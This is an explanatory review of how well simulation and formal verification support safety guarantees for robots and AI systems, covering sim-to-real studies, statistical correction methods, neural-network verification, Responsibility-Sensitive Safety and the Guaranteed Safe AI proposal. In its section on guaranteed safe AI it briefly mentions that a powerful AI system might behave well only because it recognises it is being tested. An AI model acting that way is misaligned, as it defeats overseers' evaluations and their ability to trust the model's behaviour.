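Ace is a table-tennis robot whose policy Sony AI trained by reinforcement learning in a physics simulation, starting from recorded shots. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight more professionals between February and April 2026 and beat seven of them at least once, including Miu Hirano, who once ranked fifth in the world among women. Ace won half of its matches against one opponent and a third against another. Its strong record against seven of the professionals poorly predicted its results against the eighth, Ono, who won every match despite having the lowest best world ranking of the group (296th).

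Ace's developers also relied on real data throughout. They searched for good serves in simulation, tried them on the robot and discarded those that failed. They had to discard far fewer once they simulated a range of ball tosses instead of just one. They also used match data to correct the simulator's models of the ball's flight and of its contact with the table and the racket.

Training in simulation has also succeeded in drone racing. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), a drone trained in simulation, with the help of data from physical flights, won several races against each of three human champions. But racing skill does not imply safe behaviour around others. The drone in *MonoRace* (2026) won a 2025 competition's time trial and its races against human pilots, but came third when four drones flew at once, because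 it had no collision avoidance.

*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent comparison. It rebuilt eight tabletop tasks in simulation, each from one recorded demonstration on a real robot, and had an AI coding agent write and revise control programs there. The programs then ran unchanged on four physical robots, with ten trials per task, and succeeded in 223 of 280 trials.

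| Robot | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer (two arms, gave the demonstrations) | 97% | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| ARX LIFT2 (two arms on a lift) | 80% | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid, four tasks) | 84% | 13 of 40 (33%) |

The simulated rate was within six percentage points of the real one for the three robots with fixed bases, but off by about fifty points for the humanoid. The simulation held the humanoid's lower body still, whereas on the real robot a balance controller shifts the base whenever the arms move. This effect mattered only for the humanoid, so the simulator's accuracy on the other three robots did not reveal the omission.

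Sun and colleagues also reproduced the object positions of individual real trials in simulation and ran the same program there. The outcomes matched in 95% of trials on the xTrainer and 90% on the LIFT2. With the success rates in the table, unrelated outcomes would match in about 89% of trials on the xTrainer, because it succeeds nearly every time in both settings, but in only about 65% on the LIFT2. The LIFT2 result is therefore better evidence that the simulation predicts which trials will fail.

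### Where transfer remains poor

Tasks that depend on precise contact transfer less well. *UniBYD* (2025) trained multi-fingered robot hands and reports success rates above 95% in simulation but an average of 62% on the real robot. *AffordSim* (2026) used a real robot arm to test five policies trained only on simulated data. The best averaged a 25% success rate over four tasks. On the hardest task, hanging a mug on a rack, the best two policies each succeeded once in ten trials and the other three never did.

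The simulator in *AffordSim* did predict how the policies ranked and which tasks were harder, so transfer was not the main cause of the poor results. Other groups report similar agreement. In *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm in matched simulated and real tasks, and success fell with difficulty in much the same way in both. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) also claims that, for a commercial system, simulated tests predict how policies compare on hardware.

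Ranking policies correctly is enough to choose between them, but a bound depends on the actual failure rate, which is very uncertain after only a few trials. *LLM4Robot-Bench* ran three trials per task in each environment. Even if all three fail, the true success rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. *SUGAR* (2026) reports 46 successes in 60 trials for a humanoid trained purely in simulation, which shows that the skills transferred, but the other 14 trials failed.

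### When a simulated success rate misleads

A simulation error can matter even when it doesn't make the task look hard. Sun and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into their simulations, let the coding agent practise there, and tested the resulting programs in the uncorrupted reference simulation. Practice was often still useful despite the errors. But in a cup-stacking task, they set the table 2 cm too low, and the agent's first program happened to release the cups at the right height for that table. It succeeded in 98% of practice runs, so the agent found nothing to fix. In the reference simulation, the programs from three separate attempts succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time.

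The team checked for such errors by replaying the recorded demonstration in the rebuilt world and looking at whether the robot still grasped the objects and whether their outlines matched the camera images. This flagged 13 of the 16 geometric errors that broke a working skill, but neither of the two cases in which tripling an object's mass broke one. The check missed those because a single successful demonstration looks almost the same whether the object is light or heavy.

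The same limit applies to the warehouse robot. If its logs contain only gentle braking at 2 m/s², every friction coefficient above about 0.2 fits them equally well. More logs of gentle braking would not show how the robot stops in an emergency.

### What domain randomization guarantees

When developers cannot measure a parameter, they can vary it in training. Sun and colleagues did this for mass and friction. In a task where the robot passed a mug from one arm to the other, this raised the success rate with a mug three times as heavy from 10% to 100%. With a drawer three times as heavy, the robot failed every time, with or without this variation in training.

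Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, gave this practice a theory. They treat the simulator as a set of decision problems that share the same states and actions but differ in unknown parameters such as friction. The real system is one member of the set, though nobody knows which. If π is the policy that randomized training produces and π* the best possible policy for the real system, their measure of the gap is

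V(π*) − V(π),

where V is the expected total reward in the real system. They prove upper limits on this difference, and show that under certain conditions training can succeed without any real data.

The theory also shows why memory matters. Suppose the warehouse floor may have a friction coefficient of 0.4 or 0.8. To stop within 0.6 m, the robot must travel at no more than 2.17 m/s if the coefficient is 0.4 and 3.07 m/s if it is 0.8. A policy that reacts only to the present camera image has to pick one speed for both floors. A policy with memory can brake once, observe how quickly the robot slows and then choose the right speed. Randomized training can therefore teach a policy to identify the conditions it is in, as well as to work across a range of them.

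These results are limited as evidence that a system will stay within a bound, for two reasons. First, they require the real system to belong to the simulated set, and a set of level floors with different friction does not include a ramp. Second, they concern total reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per delivery and loses 50 for a collision. If it is guaranteed to earn within 50 points of the best possible total each shift, it could make 50 fewer deliveries, or it could hit somebody once a shift.

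The guarantee can also be loose. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that the limit for uniform randomization grows as N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators, so going from 10 candidates to 100 makes it 2,000 times larger. This is partly because uniform randomization ignores any data the developers already have from the real system. The paper instead studies fitting the range of simulators to such data before training. Fitting narrows the range to plausible values, provided that the data can distinguish between different values. Logs of gentle braking, for example, cannot distinguish one high friction value from another.

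### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Testers can also measure a simulator's bias and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, SureSim, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. SureSim uses four steps to estimate a policy's average real score, on a scale from 0 to 1, over a chosen distribution of cases.

1. Draw n + N cases at random from the distribution.
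2. Recreate every case in the simulator, run the policy there and record the score fᵢ.
3. Pick n of the cases at random, run the policy on them with the real robot and record the score Yᵢ.
4. Average the simulated scores over all cases, then add the average difference between real and simulated scores over the n pairs.

As a formula, the estimate is

(1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

where the first sum covers all cases and the second only the pairs. If the simulator is too pessimistic by the same amount everywhere, the second term removes the error exactly. If its errors vary from case to case, the estimate is still right on average, but it becomes less precise. The method then computes a confidence interval that is valid for any finite number of trials.

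The first experiment used a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate. The team tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each object by averaging five real attempts from different starting positions, so 60 paired trials required 300 physical attempts. They also simulated up to 700 additional objects. Over repeated draws of 60 objects, the average real score was 0.246 and the average simulated score for the same objects was 0.188, a difference of 0.058. Adding this difference to the average simulated score over all the objects, about 0.175, gives a corrected estimate of about 0.233.

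The 90% confidence interval had an average width of 0.187 with the 60 real trials alone, and 0.16 with the simulations added. The width of such an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so reaching 0.16 with real trials alone would take about 82 of them. Badithela and colleagues report that simulation saved 20% to 25% or more of hardware trials in the two experiments where it helped.

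### Why more simulation stops helping

These savings have a ceiling, and it comes from the paired trials. When the pairs and the additional simulations are separate samples, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

Additional simulations increase N and shrink the second term towards zero, but the first term depends only on how much the simulator's error varies and the number of real trials. In the first experiment, the variance of the real scores was 0.104 and that of the differences was 0.054. With 60 pairs, unlimited simulation could therefore reduce the standard error from 0.042 to 0.030 at best. The team also resampled the simulated objects of another experiment up to 50,000 times, and SureSim reached its minimum within the first 5,000.

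In a third experiment, simulation did not help. Badithela and colleagues trained a more capable policy on seven objects, and it handled many other objects from three easy starting positions with an average real score of 0.983. The correlation between simulated and real scores was about −0.05, so a low simulated score did not predict which real trials would go badly. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores themselves (0.029 against 0.014), and none of the team's methods produced a narrower interval than real trials alone.

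This case matters for safety because the policy rarely failed, and testers who want to show that a system stays within its limits are usually studying one that rarely breaks them. Such a system's few failures may come from small details that the simulator does not reproduce, such as a slightly different grip or reflection. The experiment shows that a simulator that is useful for measuring a mediocre policy can be nearly useless for measuring a good one, though one experiment cannot show that this always happens.

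The correction also applies only to the policy and set of cases used to measure it. Adding a fourth, harder starting position to the third experiment raised the correlation from −0.05 to 0.59, with the same robot, policy and simulator. A new policy needs new paired trials because a simulator can be accurate for one policy and wrong for another, as in the Mobileye argument.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, later applied the same kind of correction to a grasping task. They ran three sets of 20 real trials with a policy called π₀.₅. The uncorrected success rates ranged from 55% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. Correction reduced the standard deviation to 2.6 points and brought the estimates close to the 65% found in a larger real sample. But simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, and at that rate the formula above implies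 that a correction based on 20 pairs should typically vary by about 12 points. Chance may explain much of the small spread after correction, since three sets are too few to measure a spread well.

### An average is not a bound

SureSim's interval contains the policy's average score with the stated confidence, but it does not limit the score of any single run. If testers record 1 for a run that breaks the limit and 0 for one that does not, the average is the probability of a violation, and the upper end of the interval is a probabilistic bound. The strength of that bound depends heavily on the number of paired trials. If the simulator and the real robot agree in all 60 pairs, this only rules out a disagreement rate above about 5%, at 95% confidence. Up to about one real run in twenty could still break the limit when the simulated run did not, and running more simulations would not reveal it.

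### Adding the largest measured error to the model

Another approach is to make the simulator pessimistic enough to cover its own errors. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames set out an influential version in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). They used it on a four-legged robot and on a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a shared robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech. They modelled both as a unicycle, a simple vehicle that drives forwards or backwards and turns.

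To measure the gap, the researchers sent the real robot to a random position, stopped it, gave it a random command and recorded its state one model step later. They compared this state with the model's prediction and combined the errors in position and heading into a single number. They repeated this many times and took the largest result as their estimate of the gap.

The guarantee comes from the same arithmetic as a run of failure-free trials. For the wheeled robot, the measured gap was 0.198, the largest error in 600 samples. The chance that 600 samples all miss the largest 0.5% of errors is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. This gives 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of new samples would fall within the gap. The full set of 2,400 samples agreed with this figure.

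Next, they added a random disturbance of up to 0.198 to every step of the model and tested controllers in this noisier simulation. The robot had to reach a goal within 200 steps without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. They accepted a controller once the tests showed, at 95% confidence, that it would succeed in at least 99% of simulated scenarios. They tried at least ten designs before settling on one, which weakens the stated confidence. However, another 20,000 simulated scenarios supported the 99% figure.

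The chosen controllers then ran on the real machines without further tuning. The wheeled robot succeeded in 40 of 40 trials and the four-legged robot in 10 of 10. This is good evidence that the method produces controllers that work, but only modest evidence that their failure rate is low. If p is the failure rate, solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.072, so at 95% confidence 40 successes rule out only failure rates above about 7%, and 10 successes only those above about 26%.

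### From one step to a whole run

The theoretical guarantee does not fill this gap, because the 99.5% applies to one step. If each of 200 steps independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the measured gap, the chance that all of them stay within it is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Without independence, the only general limit on the chance of exceeding the gap during a run is the sum of the 200 probabilities, which is 100% and so guarantees nothing. A run that exceeds the gap has left the conditions under which the simulated tests apply, though the robot won't necessarily crash. To guarantee that at least 99% of 200-step runs stay within the gap, the testers would need to reduce the chance of exceeding it to 0.00005 per step. That takes about 60,000 samples, compared with the 600 that Akella and colleagues used. The testers could also sample whole runs and measure the largest error in each.

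A gap measured step by step also doesn't show how errors accumulate. The simulation draws a new random disturbance at every step, and these largely cancel out. Over 200 steps, 1 mm errors in random directions typically add up to about 14 mm, while a worn wheel that pulls the robot 1 mm to the left at every step puts it 200 mm off course. The largest error per step is 1 mm in both cases. Simulating the worst disturbance at each step would cover the worn wheel, but would produce a much more cautious controller.

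The samples also began with the robot at rest, but a robot avoiding obstacles is usually moving. If the model is less accurate when the robot is turning at speed, the measured gap may be smaller than the true gap during the manoeuvres that avoid a collision.

### Letting the gap vary

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, March 2026) replaces a single error limit with a simulation-gap function, which gives a limit for each robot state and command. A designer can then be more cautious where the model is less accurate. In the paper's test with a small wheeled robot, the fitted function was almost constant, at about 0.112 for each position coordinate, so letting the limit vary made little difference.

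The method's main advance is that it accounts for randomness in the more detailed system. An earlier version assumed that the same command in the same state always had the same result, and a controller designed with it collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. The new version repeats each command 1,000 times to estimate the average result and allows for the uncertainty in that estimate. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

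In both comparisons, the "real" system was Gazebo, a detailed robotics simulator. The team measured the gap between a simple mathematical model and Gazebo, and did all 2,000 runs in Gazebo. Their results carry over to a physical robot only if Gazebo is close enough to reality. They leave measuring the gap between Gazebo and reality, using real data, to future work.

The theorem's 95.95% guarantee is also only that the average path reaches the target and avoids the obstacles. The average path can be safe when individual paths are not. If half the runs pass 10 cm to the left of the planned line and half pass 10 cm to the right, the average follows the line exactly, but half the runs hit a post 10 cm to one side. The 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence about individual paths. They rule out collision rates above about 0.3% for that starting point in Gazebo.

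### From simulated failure rates to real ones

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing failure rates directly. It defines a simulator as faithful if the failure rate estimated from simulated tests is within a tolerance ε of the rate estimated from real tests, with confidence of at least 1 − α. It divides the difference between the two estimates into three parts: the sampling error in the simulated estimate, the sampling error in the real estimate, and the difference between the true simulated and true real rates. Running more tests reduces the sampling errors, but only a better simulator reduces the difference between the true rates.

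They illustrate the procedure with invented figures. A vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With a tolerance of two percentage points, the confidence is about 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the number of simulations raises it to 91%. The developers then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and just meets the requirement. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtain a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulated near-miss rate.

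That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. To bound the real vehicle's rate, the developers have to add the two-point tolerance, which raises the upper limit to about 5%. The 500 real scenarios already gave about the same limit without any simulation, so in this example the 50,000 simulated runs add almost no precision about the real rate. A smaller tolerance would help, but the developers would need more real tests to establish it.

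Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness, which is that a small real sample usually contains no failures when failures are rare. Suppose the vehicle has no crashes in 500 real scenarios and none in 2,000 simulated ones. The two estimates are equal, so the simulator appears faithful at any tolerance. But the real crash rate could be as high as 0.6%, and the simulator might be unable to produce a crash at all. They also note that similar failure rates can come from quite different failures, and that their measure counts missed hazards and false alarms equally, although a missed hazard is far worse.

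They propose combining the test results with other reasons for trusting the simulator, such as the quality of its physical models and of its development. They suggest using Bayesian statistics to turn this prior evidence into a probability and update it with each test, but they leave the full method to later work. This seems the right direction for rare failures, because neither kind of test can supply enough cases. The result would depend heavily on how the developers justify their initial trust in the simulator.

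### The assumption about future cases

All these guarantees depend on how future cases relate to the ones testers sampled or simulated. SureSim requires the real and simulated cases to come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this. They used 120 objects, mostly toys, to stand for the real world and took their additional simulated objects from another collection. Akella and colleagues assume that commands and positions come from one fixed distribution. The guarantee from the simulation-gap function covers every state in a stated region, but only if the random noise keeps the distribution it had during sampling. Zhao and colleagues expect the mix of driving scenarios to change as new roads open and roadworks appear, and recommend checking the simulator again as data arrive from vehicles in use.

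Testers can still bound the failure rate after some changes in conditions. If no kind of case becomes more than k times as frequent as before, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. Suppose oily patches become 20 times as common in winter in the warehouse from the earlier example, and nothing else increases by a larger factor. A summer bound of 0.1% on overshoots then becomes a winter bound of 2%. The winter bound is much weaker but still valid, and the testers can calculate it without running new trials.

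The calculation requires knowing k. If a kind of case was missing from the sample, such as a new ramp, no finite k exists, and the old trials give no upper bound on how often the robot fails there.

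## Formal verification as proof relative to a model

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that every behaviour of a model satisfies a specification, so it does not rely on sampling. A tester who wants to know how a system behaves on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.47 has to run it on that floor or infer the result from other floors. A proof instead uses a symbol that stands for every allowed value of the coefficient. The conclusion applies only to the model, so the sim-to-real gap becomes the question of whether the model's assumptions hold for the deployed system.

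### The braking proof

Let d be the warehouse robot's distance to a stationary obstacle, v its speed, and a the deceleration that its designers assume the brakes will always deliver. Define

h = d − v²/(2a).

The second term is the stopping distance at deceleration a, so h is the clear floor that would remain after a stop at exactly that rate. Suppose h is at least zero when braking begins. Let b be the actual deceleration, which may vary from moment to moment. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate b, so h changes at the rate

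−v + vb/a = v(b/a − 1).

If b is always at least a, this rate is never negative, and h never falls below zero. The distance d equals h plus v²/(2a), so it cannot fall below zero either, and the robot does not hit the obstacle.

The proof holds for every starting speed and distance at which h is at least zero, and for every pattern of braking that never drops below a. These patterns include braking that varies because the floor's grip changes halfway through the stop, which developers never simulate if they draw one friction value per training episode.

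Suppose the designers set a to 3.92 m/s², the deceleration available at a friction coefficient of 0.4. At 2 m/s with 0.6 m of clear floor, the margin h starts at 0.09 m. On the oily floor the brakes deliver only 1.47 m/s², so h falls by about 0.62 m for every metre travelled. It reaches zero after 14 cm, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes b ≥ a, which is false on the oily floor.

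Stating the assumption as a deceleration rather than a friction coefficient is useful because it also covers worn brakes and downhill slopes, which reduce b, even if nobody listed them. On a 5% downhill ramp with a friction coefficient of 0.4, b is about 3.43 m/s², which is below the assumed value. The robot still stops in 0.58 m, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

The proof also assumes that the obstacle stays still, the brakes act at once and the robot measures its distance exactly. Designers can relax these assumptions by giving up some margin. For instance, if the sensor may overstate the distance by up to 5 cm, they subtract 5 cm from h, which leaves 4 cm.

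### Barrier certificates and reachable sets

The function h is a *barrier certificate*, a function of the system's state that meets three conditions: it is at least zero in every permitted starting state, it is negative in every forbidden state, and it never becomes negative while the system follows its model. A system with such a function cannot enter a forbidden state as long as it follows the model.

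When time advances in steps, the third condition requires only that one step from any state with h ≥ 0 leads to a state with h ≥ 0. Applying this repeatedly shows that a run starting with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0, however long it lasts. If the model has no random disturbances, there are no small chances of error to add up over the run, whereas there were with the gap measured step by step.

For braking, h comes directly from the physics. For a complicated system, developers can train a neural network to serve as the certificate and then verify that it meets the conditions. Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, a research-programme plan from May 2026, that checking a certificate takes far less work than finding one. The training can therefore be unreliable as long as the final check is sound. A *Lyapunov function* is a similar certificate for stability. It decreases along every run, which shows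 that the system settles towards its target.

*Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state the model can reach from a given set of starting states. Suppose the robot starts to brake at a speed between 1.9 and 2.0 m/s, with a deceleration between 3.92 and 7.85 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, its speed is between 1.12 and 1.61 m/s and it has travelled between 0.15 and 0.18 m. Repeating the calculation until the robot stops gives a maximum distance of 0.51 m. The obstacle is at 0.6 m, so no run in the model reaches it.

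For most systems the exact set is too complicated to compute, so tools compute a larger set with a simpler shape that contains it. If the larger set contains no forbidden states, neither does the exact set. If it does contain forbidden states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may not be able to reach any of them. The excess can grow at every step, so long runs are harder to verify than short ones.

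### Bounding and splitting a neural network

The braking proof assumes that the robot starts to brake in time. If a learned policy makes that decision, the designers also have to prove something about the network. Many networks are built from *ReLU* neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative input with zero. The following network has two of them:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

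Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1 and the output must never exceed 1.5. A verifier first bounds each neuron separately. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. The bound is loose because the two neurons can never both output 1 for the same x.

The verifier then splits the range at zero. When x is zero or positive, the second neuron outputs zero and the sum is at most 1. When x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is again at most 1. These two calculations prove the bound for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

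This procedure is called *branch and bound*. In a network with 300 ReLU neurons, the neurons can in principle be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking each one because a good bound can rule out a huge group at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best current tools combine branch and bound with linear bounds. Linear bounds limit each neuron's output by a straight-line formula, which preserves some information about how neurons depend on the same inputs.

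### What verifiers have proved

ACAS Xu is a long-standing test case for verification. It is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. The test consists of 186 claims about how the networks respond to whole ranges of inputs. Verification originally took between seconds and days per claim, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 claims with a time limit of 116 seconds per claim, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

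The 139 proofs concern the advice that a network gives for a range of inputs. Separation between two aircraft also depends on how they respond to one piece of advice after another, so even these proofs do not show that the aircraft will stay apart.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The competition grew to eleven teams and 30 sets in 2026. The table gives some of the 2026 results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

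| Problem | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Learned safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 questions were about whether small changes to an image, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 input values, could change the network's answer. The transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, yet 77 of their 200 questions remained undecided, partly because the organisers of that test had removed the easy ones.

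Proofs are also harder to obtain than correct answers. One image classifier in the competition's source material labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 66.0% both correct and robust to small changes, even though the classifier's developers had trained it to be verifiable.

Verifiers can be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. On the transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. That test contained almost no known counterexamples, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues eventually aim to require every tool to output a proof that others can check.

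### Learned controllers in a closed loop

A controller runs in a *closed loop*, where each action changes the next observation. A verifier therefore needs both the network and a model of the machine to bound the controller's behaviour over a whole run.

The safety-certificate problems in the table combine a control policy, a model of the system's motion and a learned barrier certificate in a single network. The verifier must check the certificate's conditions throughout a bounded region of states, not just near recorded examples. It proved six of the twelve certificates and refuted the other six. The refutations matter as much as the proofs, because a certificate that passes testing may still fail in an untested state.

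These systems are small. The states in the certificate problems have between two and six dimensions, and the quadrotor network has about half a million times fewer parameters than the image classifier. The quadrotor's motion also comes from a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of flight. A proof of stability therefore applies to this learned simulator, and extending it to a physical quadrotor requires a bound on the simulator's error.

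Rounding creates another gap between the model and the system. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so even the network in the proof is a slightly idealised version of the one in use. In a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted the other 16, but two other tools refuted 17, so at least one property was both proved and refuted. The competition's rules allow this in borderline cases, where a counterexample breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

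### Why perception is hard to specify

The inputs to ACAS Xu have physical meanings, so a designer can describe a dangerous range of them in numbers. Camera images are harder to describe this way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety requirements concern objects and their positions and movements, whereas a perception network receives pixels. To prove that a network detects every person, a verifier would need a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a person. Nobody knows how to write one, which is why developers train a network for the task.

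Researchers therefore verify substitute properties, most commonly *local robustness*, which means that no small change to a particular image alters the network's answer. One competition problem used tiny camera movements in indoor scenes, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases. A robot moving at 2 m/s covers that distance in five millionths of a second. These proofs do not cover the view from a metre further on, or a person who was not in the original image.

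Another substitute for the camera is a network that generates images. In one problem, the generator produces a picture from the true distance to a vehicle and four numbers that describe the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance for every input in a given range. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases and refuted it in 12. The proofs cover every picture that the generator produces for those inputs, but a real camera may produce pictures that the generator never would, for example in glare or snow.

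Zheng and colleagues recommend separating perception from decision-making and connecting them with a contract that states what the perception component must deliver and under what conditions. For the warehouse robot, the contract might require that the measured distance exceed the true distance by at most 5 cm in normal lighting. The braking proof can assume this limit, but developers still need tests to support it. The contract does not verify perception, but it lets developers measure errors in distance instead of facing an unmanageable question about images.

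### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Other road users pose a similar difficulty, because no model predicts exactly what they will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot ensure that none of them hits it. Their framework, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, therefore aims only to guarantee that the automated car never causes an accident. They turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules, and prove that a car obeying these rules meets that guarantee if other drivers behave within stated limits.

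The simplest rule concerns following another car. The safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)²/(2 b_rear) − v_f²/(2 b_front),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a_acc during that time and then brakes by at least b_rear, while the front car brakes by at most b_front. If the front car is stationary and the response time is zero, the safe distance is v²/(2b_rear), as in the warehouse proof.

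The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction. A collision can happen only after the distance has become unsafe. When it does, the rear car must begin the prescribed response, and the formula guarantees enough room to complete it. The response ends when the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument then applies to the next unsafe moment, so the proof covers a drive of any length.

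Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, a_acc of 2 m/s², b_rear of 4 m/s² and b_front of 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 56.5 m. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, the rear car needs 61.5 m and may hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the proof fails in this case. Designers could avoid assuming a maximum braking rate for the front car, but the safe distance would then be 81.5 m, and the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They conclude that such a cautious car would obstruct traffic, and that regulators should decide which assumptions are reasonable.

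The proof applies to learned driving policies too, because the rules do not depend on how a car chooses its actions. But it covers only the car's decisions, and assumes that the car perceives other road users correctly and that its brakes work. A passenger can still be hurt in an accident that another driver caused.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, including ones much more capable than a driving policy. They define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

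- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a limit as computing power increases. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and use cautious assumptions where feasible.

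Their case against relying on tests resembles the argument about simulation but adds two concerns about powerful AI systems. Such systems are likely to create new situations by their own actions, and a system might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models from level 0, where the assumptions are only implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A black-box simulator learned from data is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4 a proof connects the model to the laws of physics. Nobody can predict human behaviour accurately with an understandable model, so the paper suggests specifying a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system against all of them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does this by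 assuming that the front car may brake at any rate up to a limit.

### Whether anyone can validate the world model

The main criticism is that nobody can build such a model, or check it, for the open environments where advanced AI would operate. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. In one of its examples, engineers used a formal tool to check for internal flaws in the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one analysis that the essay cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

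The essay's example from biology is harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to verify that machines for making DNA carry little risk of harmful use. But the essay argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating the human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need measurements of the body's initial state that nobody can make.

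A reader's reply, published with the essay, objects that the proposals include much narrower guarantees. For example, proving that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens requires checking each order against the list, and does not require simulating a body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but the machine could still make a harmful sequence that is not on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and gave three replies. The first is that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.0001, this lower bound is about 37% for 10,000 steps. The calculation is sound, but someone still has to establish ε, which is another measure of the sim-to-real gap.

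They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But the programme needs a model that people can inspect and that is accurate for every other plan too, and a system may predict the results of its own plan well without having one. Wang and colleagues add that a learned model can keep everything needed to predict reward but lose a variable needed to tell a safe action from an unsafe one.

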